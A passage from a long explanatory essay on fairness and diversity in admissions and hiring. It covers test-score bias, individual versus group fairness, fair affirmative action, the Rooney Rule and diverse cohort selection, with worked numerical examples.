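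Dartmouth made tests optional during the pandemic, and 46 per cent of applicants then withheld their scores. Among disadvantaged applicants with high scores, an estimated 10.2 per cent of those who reported them got in, compared with 2.9 per cent of those who did not. The researchers could make this comparison because some applicants had sent scores that they later asked the college to ignore. Applicants who report their scores may be stronger in other ways, so the gap may overstate the benefit of reporting. Such findings helped bring back test requirements, and by March 2025 eight of the 12 Ivy Plus colleges had announced a return to them.

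The Brown Daily Herald's *SAT, ACT scores more predictive of academic success at Ivy Plus schools* (2024) quotes Elaine Allensworth, whose study of students from Chicago's public schools found that high school grades predicted college graduation better than ACT scores did. Her sample covered high school students in general, before any college had selected them. Friedman and colleagues note that test scores tend to predict better at more selective colleges, perhaps because so many applicants there have nearly perfect grades. Neither pattern shows whether the tests are biased, because a test can predict well overall and still understate one group's performance, or predict poorly but treat all groups alike.

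Better schooling can raise both scores and performance, but money can raise a score without raising performance. *Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions* (2026) cites research showing that colleges which count only an applicant's highest score favour students who can afford to take the test repeatedly. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, as in the example, taking the test twice and submitting the better score adds about 0.28 points on average. Submitting the best of four scores adds 0.51, as large as the gap between A and B.

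Fees and a lack of preparation also discourage some qualified low-income students from applying at all. No comparison of enrolled students can detect this.

Many colleges already treat equal scores differently. Sacerdote and colleagues explain that Dartmouth considers a 1400 more impressive from a small rural high school where few students reach 1200 than from a typical applicant's school. *Should Selective College Admissions be Test-Optional?* defends this approach, arguing that scores reflect family resources and school quality as well as talent. But if equal scores predict equal grades whatever a student's background, a college that wants only high first-year grades has no reason to read scores in context. A college that does so must want to reward something else, such as potential or how far a student has come.

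Test bias is also a separate question from whether requiring the test makes a class more diverse. Avery, Shi and Magouirk (2025) found in *Test-Optional College Admissions* that elite colleges enrolled more students with low scores and high grades once tests became optional, particularly first-generation and lower-income students. EconoFact's *Did Dartmouth researchers find that a test optional policy reduced its admission of disadvantaged students* also cites research in which test-optional policies increased diversity at 100 private universities. Dartmouth's experience may therefore not apply elsewhere.

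### When the outcome is biased too

Checking scores against later outcomes assumes that the outcomes are fair. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this in saying that students whose ability a test understates should do better once they are assessed by a system without the same bias. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that hiring algorithms are often trained on past hiring decisions or supervisors' ratings, which racial and gender biases can distort.

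Suppose A and B perform equally well, but B's scores are 0.5 too low. With the same noise as before, members of B should perform 0.4 better than members of A with the same scores. If supervisors also rate everyone in B 0.4 too low, the two biases will cancel out, so the groups' ratings will be equal at every score and the test will pass the check. If instead the test is accurate and the gap in performance is real, but supervisors have the same bias, members of B will get ratings 0.5 lower than members of A with the same scores, and the test will seem to strongly favour B.

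Outcomes can also mislead even when the people who record them are unbiased. For example, students who choose easier courses get better grades. Sacerdote and colleagues adjusted for the median grade in each course and still found a linear relationship between scores and grades, which makes it less likely that course choice explains their overall result.

It also matters when performance is measured. *Relative notions of fairness*, a textbook chapter, suggests that students from less privileged backgrounds might get lower grades throughout college but be equally successful at work afterwards. First-year grades would then be a poor measure of what the college hoped to achieve, even though they accurately recorded first-year performance. Grades also depend on the conditions students study under, including how the college treats them. A student who gets poor grades because of a hostile department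 or long hours in a paid job did perform worse, but the grades don't show how well that student would have done under the same conditions as others.

The same chapter calls calibration, the machine-learning counterpart of prediction invariance, only a "sanity check". An algorithm that gives everyone the average score is perfectly calibrated, although it doesn't distinguish strong applicants from weak ones. Another algorithm can be calibrated for two groups but distinguish strong applicants from weak ones in only one of them.

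### What a selector may conclude

The checks can seem to disagree even when their results are compatible. Suppose a question-by-question analysis finds no bias, the scores slightly overpredict B's performance, and more of the people selected from B turn out to be unsuitable. A noisy but accurate test would produce all of these results if B's average performance were lower. These results don't prove the test is accurate, but they give the selector no reason to add points to B's scores.

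Underprediction deserves more weight than overprediction, because noise in the scores pushes the results towards overprediction when a group has a lower average. If such a group does better than its scores predict, the scores are probably biased against it by more than the results show. The main alternative explanation is that the selector demanded more of that group in other ways, and so accepted only its strongest members.

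If the result depends on which outcome the score is checked against, the selector has to decide which outcome it wants. A hospital can justify using a score that predicts cost if it wants to reduce spending, but not if it wants to help the sickest patients. A college may find that a test predicts first-year grades equally well for two groups but underpredicts one group's graduation rate. It should then decide whether it is selecting for grades or for graduation, rather than average the two findings.

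A trustworthy outcome can narrow the range of possible answers even if it doesn't identify the right one. In the example, if equal scores predict equal performance, about a fifth of the gap is error, and B should get about 11 places instead of anywhere between 9 and 20.

Without such an outcome, the whole range remains possible, and the selector has to act on an assumption. *Relative notions of fairness* includes the option of giving up some apparent accuracy in the belief that the scores seriously understate certain groups' performance. In the example, 11 members of B lose their places if the selector wrongly trusts the scores, and 11 members of A lose theirs if the selector wrongly assumes that the groups perform equally. Neither mistake lowers the cohort's average performance much, so the selector can't choose between the assumptions by comparing the harm each would do to the cohort's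 quality.

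## Whether fairness and diversity conflict in principle

A selector who knew exactly how much of B's score gap was error would still have to decide how much the make-up of the cohort should matter. Suppose the scores in the pool of 1,000 are accurate, and the selector takes the top tenth of each group so that B gets its proportionate 20 places. The selector then admits an applicant from B who scores 1 and rejects an applicant from A with the same score.

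People disagree about what the selector has done here. Some think it has given up fairness to individuals for fairness to groups. Others think the two kinds of fairness only seem to conflict, because the people who favour each make different assumptions about why the groups differ. Diversity may also not be a kind of fairness, in which case the selector has traded some fairness for a different good.

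### Equally qualified people with different chances

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) describes a complaint that makes the conflict look real. An employer uses a model to choose whom to interview, finds that it favours men, and corrects it. A man who is then turned down for an interview complains that women with very similar qualifications got one. The employer can't answer him by quoting the overall numbers.

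Even a mild preference for underrepresented groups can violate the Lipschitz condition. Sahlgren and Laitinen's *Computing Apples and Oranges?* discusses a Finnish rule that lets an employer favor an applicant from an underrepresented group over others with "roughly the same qualifications". Suppose two such applicants are 0.05 apart on a metric that reflects only qualifications. If the employer always picks the one from the underrepresented group, their chances of selection are 1 and 0, a much larger gap than 0.05. But any deterministic tie-break between such similar applicants has the same problem, even one based on an extra year of experience.

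The pool of A and B is a clearer case of conflict with diversity, since a selector who favours high scorers can't reach parity there without giving some equal scorers different chances. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* describes an algorithm that reconciles the two aims by applying the Lipschitz condition only within each group. This avoids the conflict only by leaving out comparisons between groups, such as the man's complaint that he was treated differently from women.

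*The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) treats group and individual fairness as complementary and gives each its own test for a set of loan decisions. The group test checks whether acceptance rates are equal across groups, within some tolerance, and the individual test checks whether applicants with the same relevant attribute get the same decision. Using both tests reveals more than using either alone, but doesn't help a lender whose decisions can pass only one.

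Another reply is that similar treatment applies to groups as well as to individuals. Eva defends a condition called base rate tracking. If 60 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of another would graduate, the groups' average predicted chances of graduating should also differ by 10 percentage points. Eva argues that this respects the same ideal as individual fairness but avoids its main difficulty, which is measuring similarity, because the share of people who graduate is a natural way to compare groups. Swapping the predictions of a strong and a weak applicant in the same group leaves the group's average unchanged, so the condition does not detect it. Eva relies on other group measures, such as equal error rates, to detect such swaps when there are many.

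Base rate tracking also requires predictions to differ between groups when their base rates differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* questions the intuition behind this requirement with the example of airport security, where everyone's bags are scanned even though some passengers pose more risk than others. Many people think the procedure is fair because it treats everyone the same despite those differences in risk.

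### Different assumptions about the cause

Binns argues that individual and group fairness do not conflict in principle. People tend to associate individual fairness with consistency and group fairness with egalitarianism, but a similarity metric can also include egalitarian concerns. One such concern, from luck egalitarianism, is that people should not be worse off because of circumstances they did not choose. For example, if two applicants have the same exam score but one took the exam in a second language, the metric can treat that applicant as more able.

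In Binns's main example, a college admissions panel has to decide why one group has lower SAT scores. If the panel concludes that adversity lowers the group's scores by 100 points on average, it can adopt a metric that treats a 1500 from a member of that group as similar to a 1600 from anyone else. The same conclusion could justify statistical parity. If the panel instead attributes the gap to personal choices, such as how hard people study, it can compare the scores without adjustment, or choose a group measure that allows for the gap, such as equal calibration, which requires predictions to be equally reliable for each group.

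| Assumed cause of the disparity | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Metric based on unadjusted scores | Equal calibration |
| Unjust social structures | Metric adjusted for group membership | Statistical parity |

On this view, the conflict is between the assumptions in the table's rows, not between individual and group fairness in its columns. It seems to be between the columns because people usually compare an unadjusted metric with statistical parity, and the two rest on different assumptions. An adjusted metric would conflict with equal calibration in the same way. The man who lost his interview has a complaint only if he rejects the employer's assumption about why women's applications looked weaker. Binns connects the rows with the two assumptions of Friedler and colleagues, that scores can be taken at face value or that the groups are really equal.

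Group measures can conflict with each other for the same reason, as they did in a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts which defendants will reoffend. Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. But among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had classed a far larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants as high risk.

Binns's argument works well for the pool of A and B if the whole gap in scores is error. Adding 0.5 to B's scores and then applying a cutoff selects the same people as taking the top tenth of each group. In other cases, the measures within a row conflict. If the gap is real and the test is noisy but unbiased, the unadjusted metric requires equal chances for equal scores, even though the scores are not equally calibrated. If the test gives only half of B scores that are too low, parity gives B the right number of places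 but gives most of them to the wrong half.

A larger gap in the argument is that neither row describes a selector who thinks the disparity has an innocent cause but still wants a diverse cohort. Such a selector can't tell the rejected applicant that the scores were misleading.

Binns also considers whether individual fairness has a special claim because it treats people as individuals. Lawyers sometimes speak of individualised justice, which means judging each case on its own, without generalising from similar ones. Binns argues that individual fairness doesn't do this either, because it gives the same result to everyone with the same features. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, disagrees. If the features include something unique to each person, such as a fingerprint or DNA sequence, a metric can put every pair of people at distance 1. Selectors may then judge every case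 on its own, but only because every possible rule satisfies the Lipschitz condition.

### Fleisher's objections

Both views assume that individual fairness captures what it means to treat individuals fairly. Fleisher gives four reasons to doubt this.

One objection to individual fairness is that treating similar applicants similarly permits a selector to reject every applicant. Fleisher constructs more cases of this kind by making everyone's result worse by the same amount for no good reason. For example, a tool like COMPAS could add the same amount to every defendant's risk score. One possible reply is that such decisions are wrong but not unfair. Fleisher doubts that wrongness and unfairness can be separated so easily, since many accounts of fairness require that people's treatment be justifiable to them. Räz gives a narrower reply, that rejecting everyone need not be discrimination because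 no group does worse than another.

But Räz also shows how to exploit the condition to harm a particular group. Suppose a model scores applicants' suitability from 0 to 1, and one group has unusually many members between 0.4 and 0.5. The selector lowers everyone in that band to 0.4 and takes 0.1 off every score above it. No two applicants' scores end up further apart than before, so the new scores are individually fair if the old ones were. If both groups have the same share of members above the band, the targeted group's average falls further. Another of Räz's manipulations reverses the order within a band, putting weaker applicants ahead of stronger ones.

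Fleisher's next objection is that the people who judge similarity may share a bias. Several researchers propose to learn the metric from human judges, hoping that with enough judges the errors will cancel out. But averaging removes only random errors, so adding judges will not help if most of them underrate the same group without realising it. Fleisher therefore recommends checking group measures as well, because a bias in the metric may be visible only in a group's overall results.

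Eva finds the alternatives to human judges no better. A selector could train a second algorithm to find the characteristics that predict success and base the metric on those. Someone would then have to check that this algorithm was fair, and using individual fairness for the check would require yet another metric. Dwork and colleagues also suggest considering how people want to be compared. Eva imagines a member of an ethnic minority who is optimistic about race relations and chooses a metric that can't detect racial bias. The algorithm could satisfy that metric without being fair.

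Another difficulty is that some values may have no common scale. Fleisher describes a committee that can't decide between two applicants, Bridget and Claire, who have the same grades and SAT score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320. The committee could reasonably remain undecided, even though Claire's application has improved. If the two had been exactly equal before, any improvement should have led the committee to choose Claire.

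Fleisher argues that no metric can represent the committee's judgments about Bridget and Claire, using each applicant's distance from an ideal student. The committee can't choose between them either before or after Claire's retake, so Bridget must be as far from the ideal as Claire is at both times. But the retake must have brought Claire closer to the ideal, so Bridget's distance can't equal both of Claire's.

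The contradiction arises only if distance has to express who is better, and individual fairness doesn't require that. A metric could put Bridget and both versions of Claire within 0.05 of one another, and the committee could give them similar chances without ranking them. The harder part of the objection is that nobody may be able to justify 0.05 over 0.2, since choosing the number means weighing charity work against science. Sahlgren and Laitinen discuss a suggestion by Hsieh that some values come in clumps, like grades for essays. The committee could treat everyone in its top clump as equal, whatever their exact scores, though it would still have to decide where the clump ended.

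### The charge of emptiness

Fleisher's remaining objection is that nobody can build a metric without first deciding what is fair. For example, one university trains an admissions system on past decisions that favoured white applicants, and the system learns to favour them even when applications are otherwise equivalent. The system predicts success accurately, because racism at the university and in the job market holds Black students back. Another university adds points to Black applicants' SAT scores, because the test may be biased and these applicants usually have less access to test preparation. Its metric counts a white applicant with 1400 and a Black applicant with 1250 as similar.

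Both systems consider race, and each satisfies the Lipschitz condition under some metric. Fleisher thinks the second is clearly fairer than the first, or at least less unfair. But similarity does not explain why, so the judgement must be based on something other than similarity.

Philosophers have long made the same charge against "treat like cases alike". Fleisher traces it in contemporary ethics to William Frankena in 1966, and cites the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's point that lawyers arguing over precedent usually disagree about whether two cases are alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that both sides in the COMPAS dispute could invoke the maxim, since it could mean that people with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend, or that people who are equally likely to reoffend should get the same score. *Fairness as Equal Concession* traces both statistical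 parity and the opposing idea of anti-classification, which restricts the use of group labels, to the same maxim.

A good defence against this charge gives up the claim that similar treatment defines fairness. Fleisher accepts that a metric could usefully combine many separate moral judgements, and the Lipschitz condition would then help to find decisions that violate them. If the metric is public, as Dwork and colleagues wanted, selectors also have to apply it to every pair of applicants, including pairs they would prefer not to discuss.

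Suppose the second university publishes a distance of 0.02 between the white applicant with 1400 and the Black applicant with 1250. It can't give one a 70 per cent chance of admission and the other 50 per cent. Suppose it also publishes a distance of 0.3 between the white applicant with 1400 and a white applicant with 1250. By the triangle inequality, the two applicants with 1250 must be at least 0.28 apart. The university must therefore acknowledge that it regards two people with the same score as quite different, and critics can ask it why.

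The first university would have a much harder time defending its metric, which separates Black and white applicants only because other people will treat the Black applicants badly. Publishing the metric wouldn't prove the policy unfair, but it would make the policy hard to pass off as neutral. Even publishing Räz's extreme metric would be revealing, since the selector would be declaring that no two applicants were alike.

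### Unfair treatment and mistaken treatment

A public metric also helps rejected applicants show that a decision was unfair and not just mistaken. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) formalize this difference in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* They imagine a rejected applicant who graduates with distinction from a similar university. This suggests that the first university misjudged the applicant, but not that it was unfair. The case for unfairness is stronger if the first university admitted a friend from the same school with lower grades and test scores.

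Ben-David and colleagues require every measure of fairness to be comparative. If all possible applicants had identical features, there would be nobody to compare, so no decision could count as unfair. For individual measures, they also require that whenever a rule is unfair, its treatment of some set of at most *k* people is enough to prove it, however the selector treats everyone else.

For the Lipschitz condition, *k* is 2, because two similar people with very different chances of selection are enough to prove a violation. Other measures of individual fairness require more people. Ben-David and colleagues propose one under which an applicant whose qualities lie between those of accepted applicants should also be accepted. If the only qualities are grades and test scores, proving a violation takes up to four people. When four are needed, three accepted applicants form a triangle on a graph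 of grades against scores, and the rejected applicant lies inside it.

A few decisions cannot show that a selection process violates statistical parity, because the groups' selection rates could still be equal once we count enough other applicants. A member of an underrepresented group can therefore know that the rates are unequal without being able to show that any particular decision was unfair.

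Ben-David and colleagues also think an individual measure should identify who has been treated unfairly. A violation of Dwork and colleagues' condition shows only that two people were treated too differently, while under meritocratic fairness the person treated unfairly is the better applicant with the worse chance.

By that standard, the number of complaints can be a poor guide to the number of places at stake. If the scores for A and B are accurate and the selector takes the top tenth of each group, about 94 members of A score between 0.78 and 1.28 and are rejected. Nearly all of them can point to someone in B who was selected with a lower score, but only 11 would have had a place under a single cutoff for the whole pool.

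If B's scores are instead 0.5 too low and the selector uses that cutoff, B loses 11 places to people in A who would perform worse. The rejected applicants can't prove this, because the published scores show the opposite. A selector who responds only to documented complaints will therefore receive them only in the first case, from applicants in A.

Removing complaints can also make things worse. In another example from Ben-David and colleagues, a selector accepts only one of many similar applicants, so all the others have grounds for complaint. The smallest change that removes every complaint is to reject that applicant too, which helps nobody.

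On this account, and contrary to Fleisher's view, a college that rejects every applicant makes a mistake about the able ones but does not treat them unfairly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry includes both kinds of complaint and treats the choice of word as less important. Either way, the college has treated its able applicants badly.

### Diversity as a separate value

The reasons for wanting a diverse cohort often have little to do with any applicant's claim to a place. A college that wants varied opinions in its seminars, for example, isn't correcting an injustice to the applicants who hold them. If diversity is a value separate from fairness, the selector can admit that the applicant from A with a score of 1 has a real complaint, but argue that the benefit to the cohort justifies the unfairness.

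In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) draws a related distinction between fairness and justice, rather than fairness and diversity, using "fairness" for procedures and "justice" for their results. A procedure is non-discriminatory if its predictions are equally reliable across groups. Two further questions are whether the burdens on individuals are proportionate and whether the results fit a just distribution across society. A selector could therefore run a fair procedure and still have reason to change its results.

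Hinsch's criterion for procedures is open to doubt, because even an accurate test of applicants can fail it when the groups' averages differ. But one could keep the distinction between procedures and results and use a different criterion.

*Entrofy Your Cohort* (2019) recommends, on practical grounds, judging merit first and considering diversity only among candidates who are good enough. When a single score mixes the two, nobody can explain why a particular candidate did or did not get in. Separating them makes the reasons clearer, but two equally good candidates can still have different chances at the second stage.

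Treating diversity as a separate value also means that individual fairness can no longer be a hard constraint. Anyone who wants to balance the two has to allow some violations of individual fairness and say how large they may be.

Fairness and diversity are also easier to separate for some concepts of diversity than for others. They are distinct aims when people value diversity because varied groups solve problems better. But people who value normic diversity often do so because a dominant group has unjustly kept others out. In their view, a cohort drawn almost entirely from that group is evidence of unfairness, so it would be odd for them to describe diversity as competing with fairness.

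### Diversity as a qualification

A selector might try to avoid the conflict by counting an applicant's contribution to diversity as a relevant feature. If the task is to assemble a varied class, two applicants with the same score may not be similar for that task. The metric can then place them apart, which allows their chances of selection to differ without violating the Lipschitz condition.

This makes it important to say which features are relevant, because almost any feature could serve some aim of the selector's. Wisniewska (2024), in *Merit and Reaction Qualifications*, discusses a shoe shop where a white salesperson would sell more shoes than a Black one because the customers are racist. A salesperson who was good at blackmail might also sell more. Wisniewska argues that neither trait is a merit, because serving an employer's aims is not the same as doing the job well. A qualification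 should also be something applicants can know about in advance, and considering it should not make the selection discriminatory.

An applicant's contribution to diversity could pass these tests in some cases. A college can reasonably regard discussion between students as part of their education, and it can announce that it values experience of rural life. But applicants can't know in advance how much they will add, because that depends on who else is chosen. If an applicant from group A and one from group B compete for the last place, the one from B makes the cohort more representative only if B is still short of its share.

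A similarity metric has to give this pair of applicants a single distance. If their scores are equal and the distance is 0, the selector can't favour the applicant from B even when B has too few places. If the distance is large, the selector may favour either applicant, including the one who would make the cohort less representative. No fixed distance allows a preference only when it would make the cohort more representative.

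Even two identical applicants can contribute differently to a cohort. Suppose a college needs one oboist for its orchestra and two equally good ones apply. The first one admitted adds a great deal, and the second adds almost nothing. A coin toss gives both the same chance and ensures that the college gets exactly one. But coordinating who gets in together can't raise a group's expected number of places, which is always the sum of its members' chances of admission.

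A fixed metric works better for normic diversity. If A is the norm, each person from B who replaces someone from A in a cohort of 100 raises the share from outside the norm by one percentage point, whoever else is selected. The metric can also work for representative diversity while B has well under 20 places, since every extra place for B brings the cohort closer to the pool's composition by the same amount. It becomes much less reliable with several attributes, because whether a woman from a city or a man from a remote village adds more diversity depends on whether the rest of the cohort has too few women or too few villagers.

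## Selection rules that try to serve both

A selector who wants both similar treatment and a diverse cohort usually has to accept less of one of them or lower expected performance. Researchers have proposed several rules for making this trade-off. The rules differ in who is made worse off, and they are based on different assumptions about why B's scores are lower.

### Fair affirmative action

Dwork and colleagues designed a rule called fair affirmative action for selectors who want parity between groups that are far apart under the metric. It keeps the Lipschitz condition for people in the same group and relaxes it for people in different groups. One reason they give is that preferential treatment by its nature treats the groups differently. Another is that distances between groups may be less reliable than distances within them.

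The selector matches each member of the protected group, B, with one or more members of the other group, A. The matches must cover A evenly, and the selector chooses the matching with the smallest average distance between matched applicants. It then finds the best individually fair rule for A, counting what it would gain or lose on the matched members of B as well as on A. The selector gives each member of B the chance of selection that the rule gives their counterparts in A. Because the matches cover A evenly, both groups have the same selection rate.

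This solves the problem in the loan example, where 90 of the 100 protected people were in the low-credit cluster and parity forced the lender to ignore creditworthiness. The lender can now show the better offer to all the unprotected people in the high-credit cluster, who make up nine-tenths of the unprotected population. Nine-tenths of the protected group must then see it too, so the lender shows it to the 10 in the high-credit cluster and to 80 of the 90 in the low-credit cluster, chosen by lottery. A low-credit member of the protected group therefore has an 89 per cent chance of seeing the better offer, while an almost identical person outside the group has no chance of seeing it.

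In the pool of A and B, the closest match for each member of B is someone in A who scores half a point higher. Suppose the metric treats a one-point difference in score as a distance of 0.2, and there are 100 places. Each member of A then has a selection chance of 0.2 × max(0, score + 0.19), and each member of B has a chance of 0.2 × max(0, score + 0.69). B gets 20 places, up from 12 under the smooth rule that ignored groups. An applicant who scores 1 has a 24 per cent chance in A and a 34 per cent chance in B.

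This gap of 10 percentage points violates the full Lipschitz condition, but taking the top tenth of each group produces a gap of 100 points between the same two people. For each member of the protected group, the largest violation is the most by which any gap between them and someone in the other group exceeds what the metric allows. Dwork and colleagues prove that, in general, the average of these largest violations can't exceed the average distance between matched people, which is 0.1 here.

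The rule also spreads the loss across many members of A. About 485 of them had some chance of a place under the smooth rule that ignored groups. Each one's chance falls by at most 1.6 percentage points, and nobody in A loses a guaranteed place.

The full procedure is stricter than this example because the matching must also satisfy the Lipschitz condition within B. Two members of B whose scores differ by one point must share at least 80 per cent of their counterparts in A. Strong members of B are therefore matched with some middling members of A, and the chance of selection rises less steeply with score in B than in A.

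If a selector instead dropped the condition between groups and required only parity, it could give B's places to the wrong people, as in the self-fulfilling prophecy, where the selector deliberately picks unqualified members of a group. The matching makes this harder by tying strong members of B to strong members of A. Dwork and colleagues leave open how to treat several protected groups that overlap, such as women and an ethnic minority.

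### Adjusting the metric

Dwork and colleagues also suggest changing the metric until the Lipschitz condition produces parity by itself. The new metric should stay as close as possible to the old one while putting the groups at a small earthmover distance from each other. They would mainly change the distances between applicants in different groups, because scores may not mean the same thing in both groups.

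For A and B, this amounts to adding 0.5 to every score in B. Under the smooth rule, each applicant's chance of selection is then the same as in the example of fair affirmative action. But the two applicants who score 1 are now 0.1 apart, so the gap in their chances no longer violates individual fairness.

The two approaches therefore need different justifications. Under fair affirmative action, the selector accepts that the two applicants are equally good and gives one a better chance for the sake of parity. With an adjusted metric, the selector claims that the applicant from B is better than the score indicates. That claim is true of performance if the gap is measurement error. If the gap is real, the claim is false of performance but might still be true of potential. A selector who thinks half of the gap is error could add 0.25 to B's scores, which gives B about 16 places under the smooth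 rule.

To decide how large the adjustment should be, Dwork and colleagues propose using machine learning to build a similarity metric for the general population, then asking experts which members of that population each member of the protected group most resembles. Because experts are expensive, Dwork and colleagues also ask how few comparisons would be enough to reconstruct a nearly correct metric.

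### Comparison within groups

Kearns, Roth and Wu (2017), in *Meritocratic Fairness for Cross-Population Selection*, define a candidate's quality as their position relative to others in the same group, which avoids comparing scores across groups. Their example is a university department that can hire three people in any field. Citation counts and letters of recommendation follow different conventions in each field and can't be compared directly, but the department can compare each candidate with others in the same field. Kearns and colleagues note that some affirmative action policies rest on a similar claim about SAT scores, since only some groups can afford coaching and repeated tests.

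This rule takes the top tenth of A and the top tenth of B, which gives 80 places to A and 20 to B. If the groups perform equally well and B's scores are too low, this is the right cohort. The selector does not need to know the size of the error, because within-group ranks stay correct if the test takes half a point off every score in B, squeezes B's scores together or distorts them in any other way that preserves their order. The ranks become wrong when the bias varies within a group in a way that changes the order.

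If the gap is real, the rule is open to dispute, because an applicant from A who would perform at 1.25 loses a place to one from B who would perform at 0.8. The method can't reveal this problem because it defines the groups as equally good, so the median member of B counts as equal to the median member of A, whatever either can do. A selector might still defend the result as a way to reward people for how far they have come relative to others with similar opportunities, but it would then have to show that the groups divide people by opportunity. The University of California's former policy of judging students partly by their standing in their own high school used a more direct measure of opportunity than race.

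A candidate's rank within the pool is also only an estimate of their rank in the whole population the applicants come from, which is what Kearns and colleagues want to know. The person a tenth of the way down B's list of 200 could easily be 8 or 12 per cent of the way down in that population. The typical error is half as large for A's list of 800.

This uncertainty makes exact fairness demanding. Kearns and colleagues require that, once the pool is known, a candidate never has a better chance than a truly better one. When two candidates from different groups have almost the same rank, the selector can't tell who is better and must give them equal chances. Each of them also has close neighbours who must get the same chance, and so on until the requirement covers almost everybody. Kearns and colleagues prove that in the worst case the selector can do little better than a lottery that gives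 everyone the same chance.

FairTop adds random noise to a score based on each candidate's rank and selects the candidates with the highest noisy scores. A worse candidate can have a higher chance of selection than a better one, but only up to a ratio that the selector sets. In a simulation that filled 15 places from groups of 100 and 50 candidates, the illustrated setting guaranteed only that this ratio would stay below about 22,000, but the largest ratio observed was 1.56. Those selected stood about 20 percentile points lower, on average, than the best possible 15. This loss shrinks as the groups grow.

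### A required place on the shortlist

In 2002 the National Football League began requiring teams to interview at least one minority candidate for each head coach vacancy, in response to concern about how few head coaches were African American. Companies including Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft later adopted versions of this "Rooney Rule". Critics worry that the rule makes employers interview weaker candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, worked out when the rule improves a shortlist.

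In this model, the minority is α times the size of the majority, and both groups have the same distribution of potential. A committee divides each minority candidate's potential by a bias factor β before ranking the candidates. Potential follows a power law, in which the share of people above a level *t* is 1/*t*^(1 + δ). When δ is small, a few people have far more potential than everyone else, a pattern also seen in scientists' citations and musicians' sales. If the committee's shortlist has no minority candidate, the rule replaces the lowest-ranked person on it with the highest-ranked minority candidate.

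The calculation is simplest with two finalists and a committee so biased that it ranks the whole majority above the whole minority. Let *z* be the expected potential of the majority's best candidate. In a large pool, the majority's second-best candidate has an expected potential of *z* × δ/(1 + δ), and the minority's best has *z* × α^(1/(1 + δ)). The rule swaps one for the other, so it raises expected quality if and only if

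α > (δ/(1 + δ))^(1 + δ)

Group B is a quarter the size of A, so α is 0.25. If δ is 1, the right-hand side is also 0.25, and the rule doesn't change quality on average. It raises quality if δ is smaller and lowers it if δ is larger. The best candidate from B beats the second-best from A only 36 per cent of the time, but when δ is small, the occasional large gains from exceptional B candidates outweigh the frequent small losses.

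When the bias is weaker, the committee's ranking contains some information, and overruling it is riskier. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a rule which helps with a given number of finalists also helps with more, because the person who loses the place is weaker when there are more finalists. Under their general formula, if δ is 1 and the groups have the relative sizes of A and B, the rule never helps with two finalists, helps with three if β is above about 3, and helps with five if β is above about 1.7. If the groups are equal in size, a β of about 1.9 is enough even with two finalists.

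A bell-shaped distribution produces fewer exceptional performers. In the pool of A and B, the best of B's 200 members would on average perform at about 2.7 and the second-best of A's 800 at about 2.9, even if the groups are equally able. Requiring a shortlist of two to include someone from B would therefore slightly lower its expected quality. With 100 places, the requirement would change nothing, because the cutoff already selects 9 people from B.

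*Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi, 2022) studies a stronger version that requires a minimum number from each affected group. A minimum of 20 for B gives the same cohort as taking the top tenth of each group, so it is right or wrong in the same circumstances. Emelianov and colleagues showed that parity can also raise quality when one group's scores are merely noisier. In each case, the lowest-ranked people from A who would otherwise have got in lose their places.

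Kleinberg and Raghavan also show how to estimate the committee's bias from its record. If 100 separate hires from pools like this one included 10 people from B, when 20 would be expected without bias, the most likely value of β is 1.5 if δ is 1. This estimate assumes that the groups are equally able, and an employer can't use it to test that assumption, because a real difference in performance would look like bias.

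### Choosing the cohort as a whole

Instead of ranking applicants and then correcting the result, a selector can give every possible cohort a value and choose the best one. Schumann, Counts and colleagues (2019), in *The Diverse Cohort Selection Problem*, use an objective with diminishing returns. They add up the quality of the people chosen from each group, take the square root of each group's total, and add the square roots together:

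value of a cohort = √(total quality from group 1) + √(total quality from group 2) + …

Suppose a selector has two places to fill and three candidates. Two candidates are from the same group and have qualities of 0.6 and 0.5, and the third is from another group and has a quality of 0.3. Choosing the best two gives √(0.6 + 0.5), or about 1.05. Choosing the candidates with 0.6 and 0.3 gives √0.6 + √0.3, or about 1.32, so the selector passes over the candidate with 0.5.

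This objective builds in the egalitarian concept of diversity. If all applicants were equally good, it would give A and B 50 places each, although B is only a fifth of the pool. A selector who wants a representative cohort could multiply each group's total by its share of the pool before taking the square root.

The result also depends on where the scale of quality starts. The objective gives B about 26 of the 100 places if quality is the score itself, but about 41 if the selector first adds 3 points to everyone's score. The extra points don't change the ranking of applicants or the gaps between them, but they make the people already chosen from A count for more, so A's returns diminish faster. Test scores usually have no natural zero, so by choosing a scale the selector can unintentionally determine how strongly the rule favours diversity.

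Schumann and colleagues tested their method on about 4,500 applications to a large American graduate programme in computer science. They used two years of data to model applicants' quality and simulated admissions for a third year. The method also chooses whom to assess further. It compares the cohort that looks best on current estimates with the one that would be best if those estimates were wrong in the way least favourable to that first cohort. Among the applicants in only one of the two cohorts, it selects the one whose estimated quality is least certain for either a review of the application or an interview, which takes six times the resources.

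| Groups used | Diversity value, actual cohort | Diversity value, simulated cohort | Total quality, actual cohort | Total quality, simulated cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 11.8 | 12.1 | 74 | 72 |
| Region of origin | 20.5 | 22.1 | 74 | 64 |

Schumann and colleagues seem too generous to their method when they describe a large gain in diversity for a slight drop in quality. They report the square root of total quality, which makes the losses look smaller. Without the square root, total quality falls by about 2 per cent when the method selects for gender diversity and 13 per cent when it selects for regional diversity. The same method reached a total of 80 when it selected for quality alone, and against that fairer baseline the losses are about 10 and 20 per cent. These figures also depend on the researchers' own model of quality, on extra interviews that they simulated, and on the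 assumption that everyone who gets an offer accepts it.

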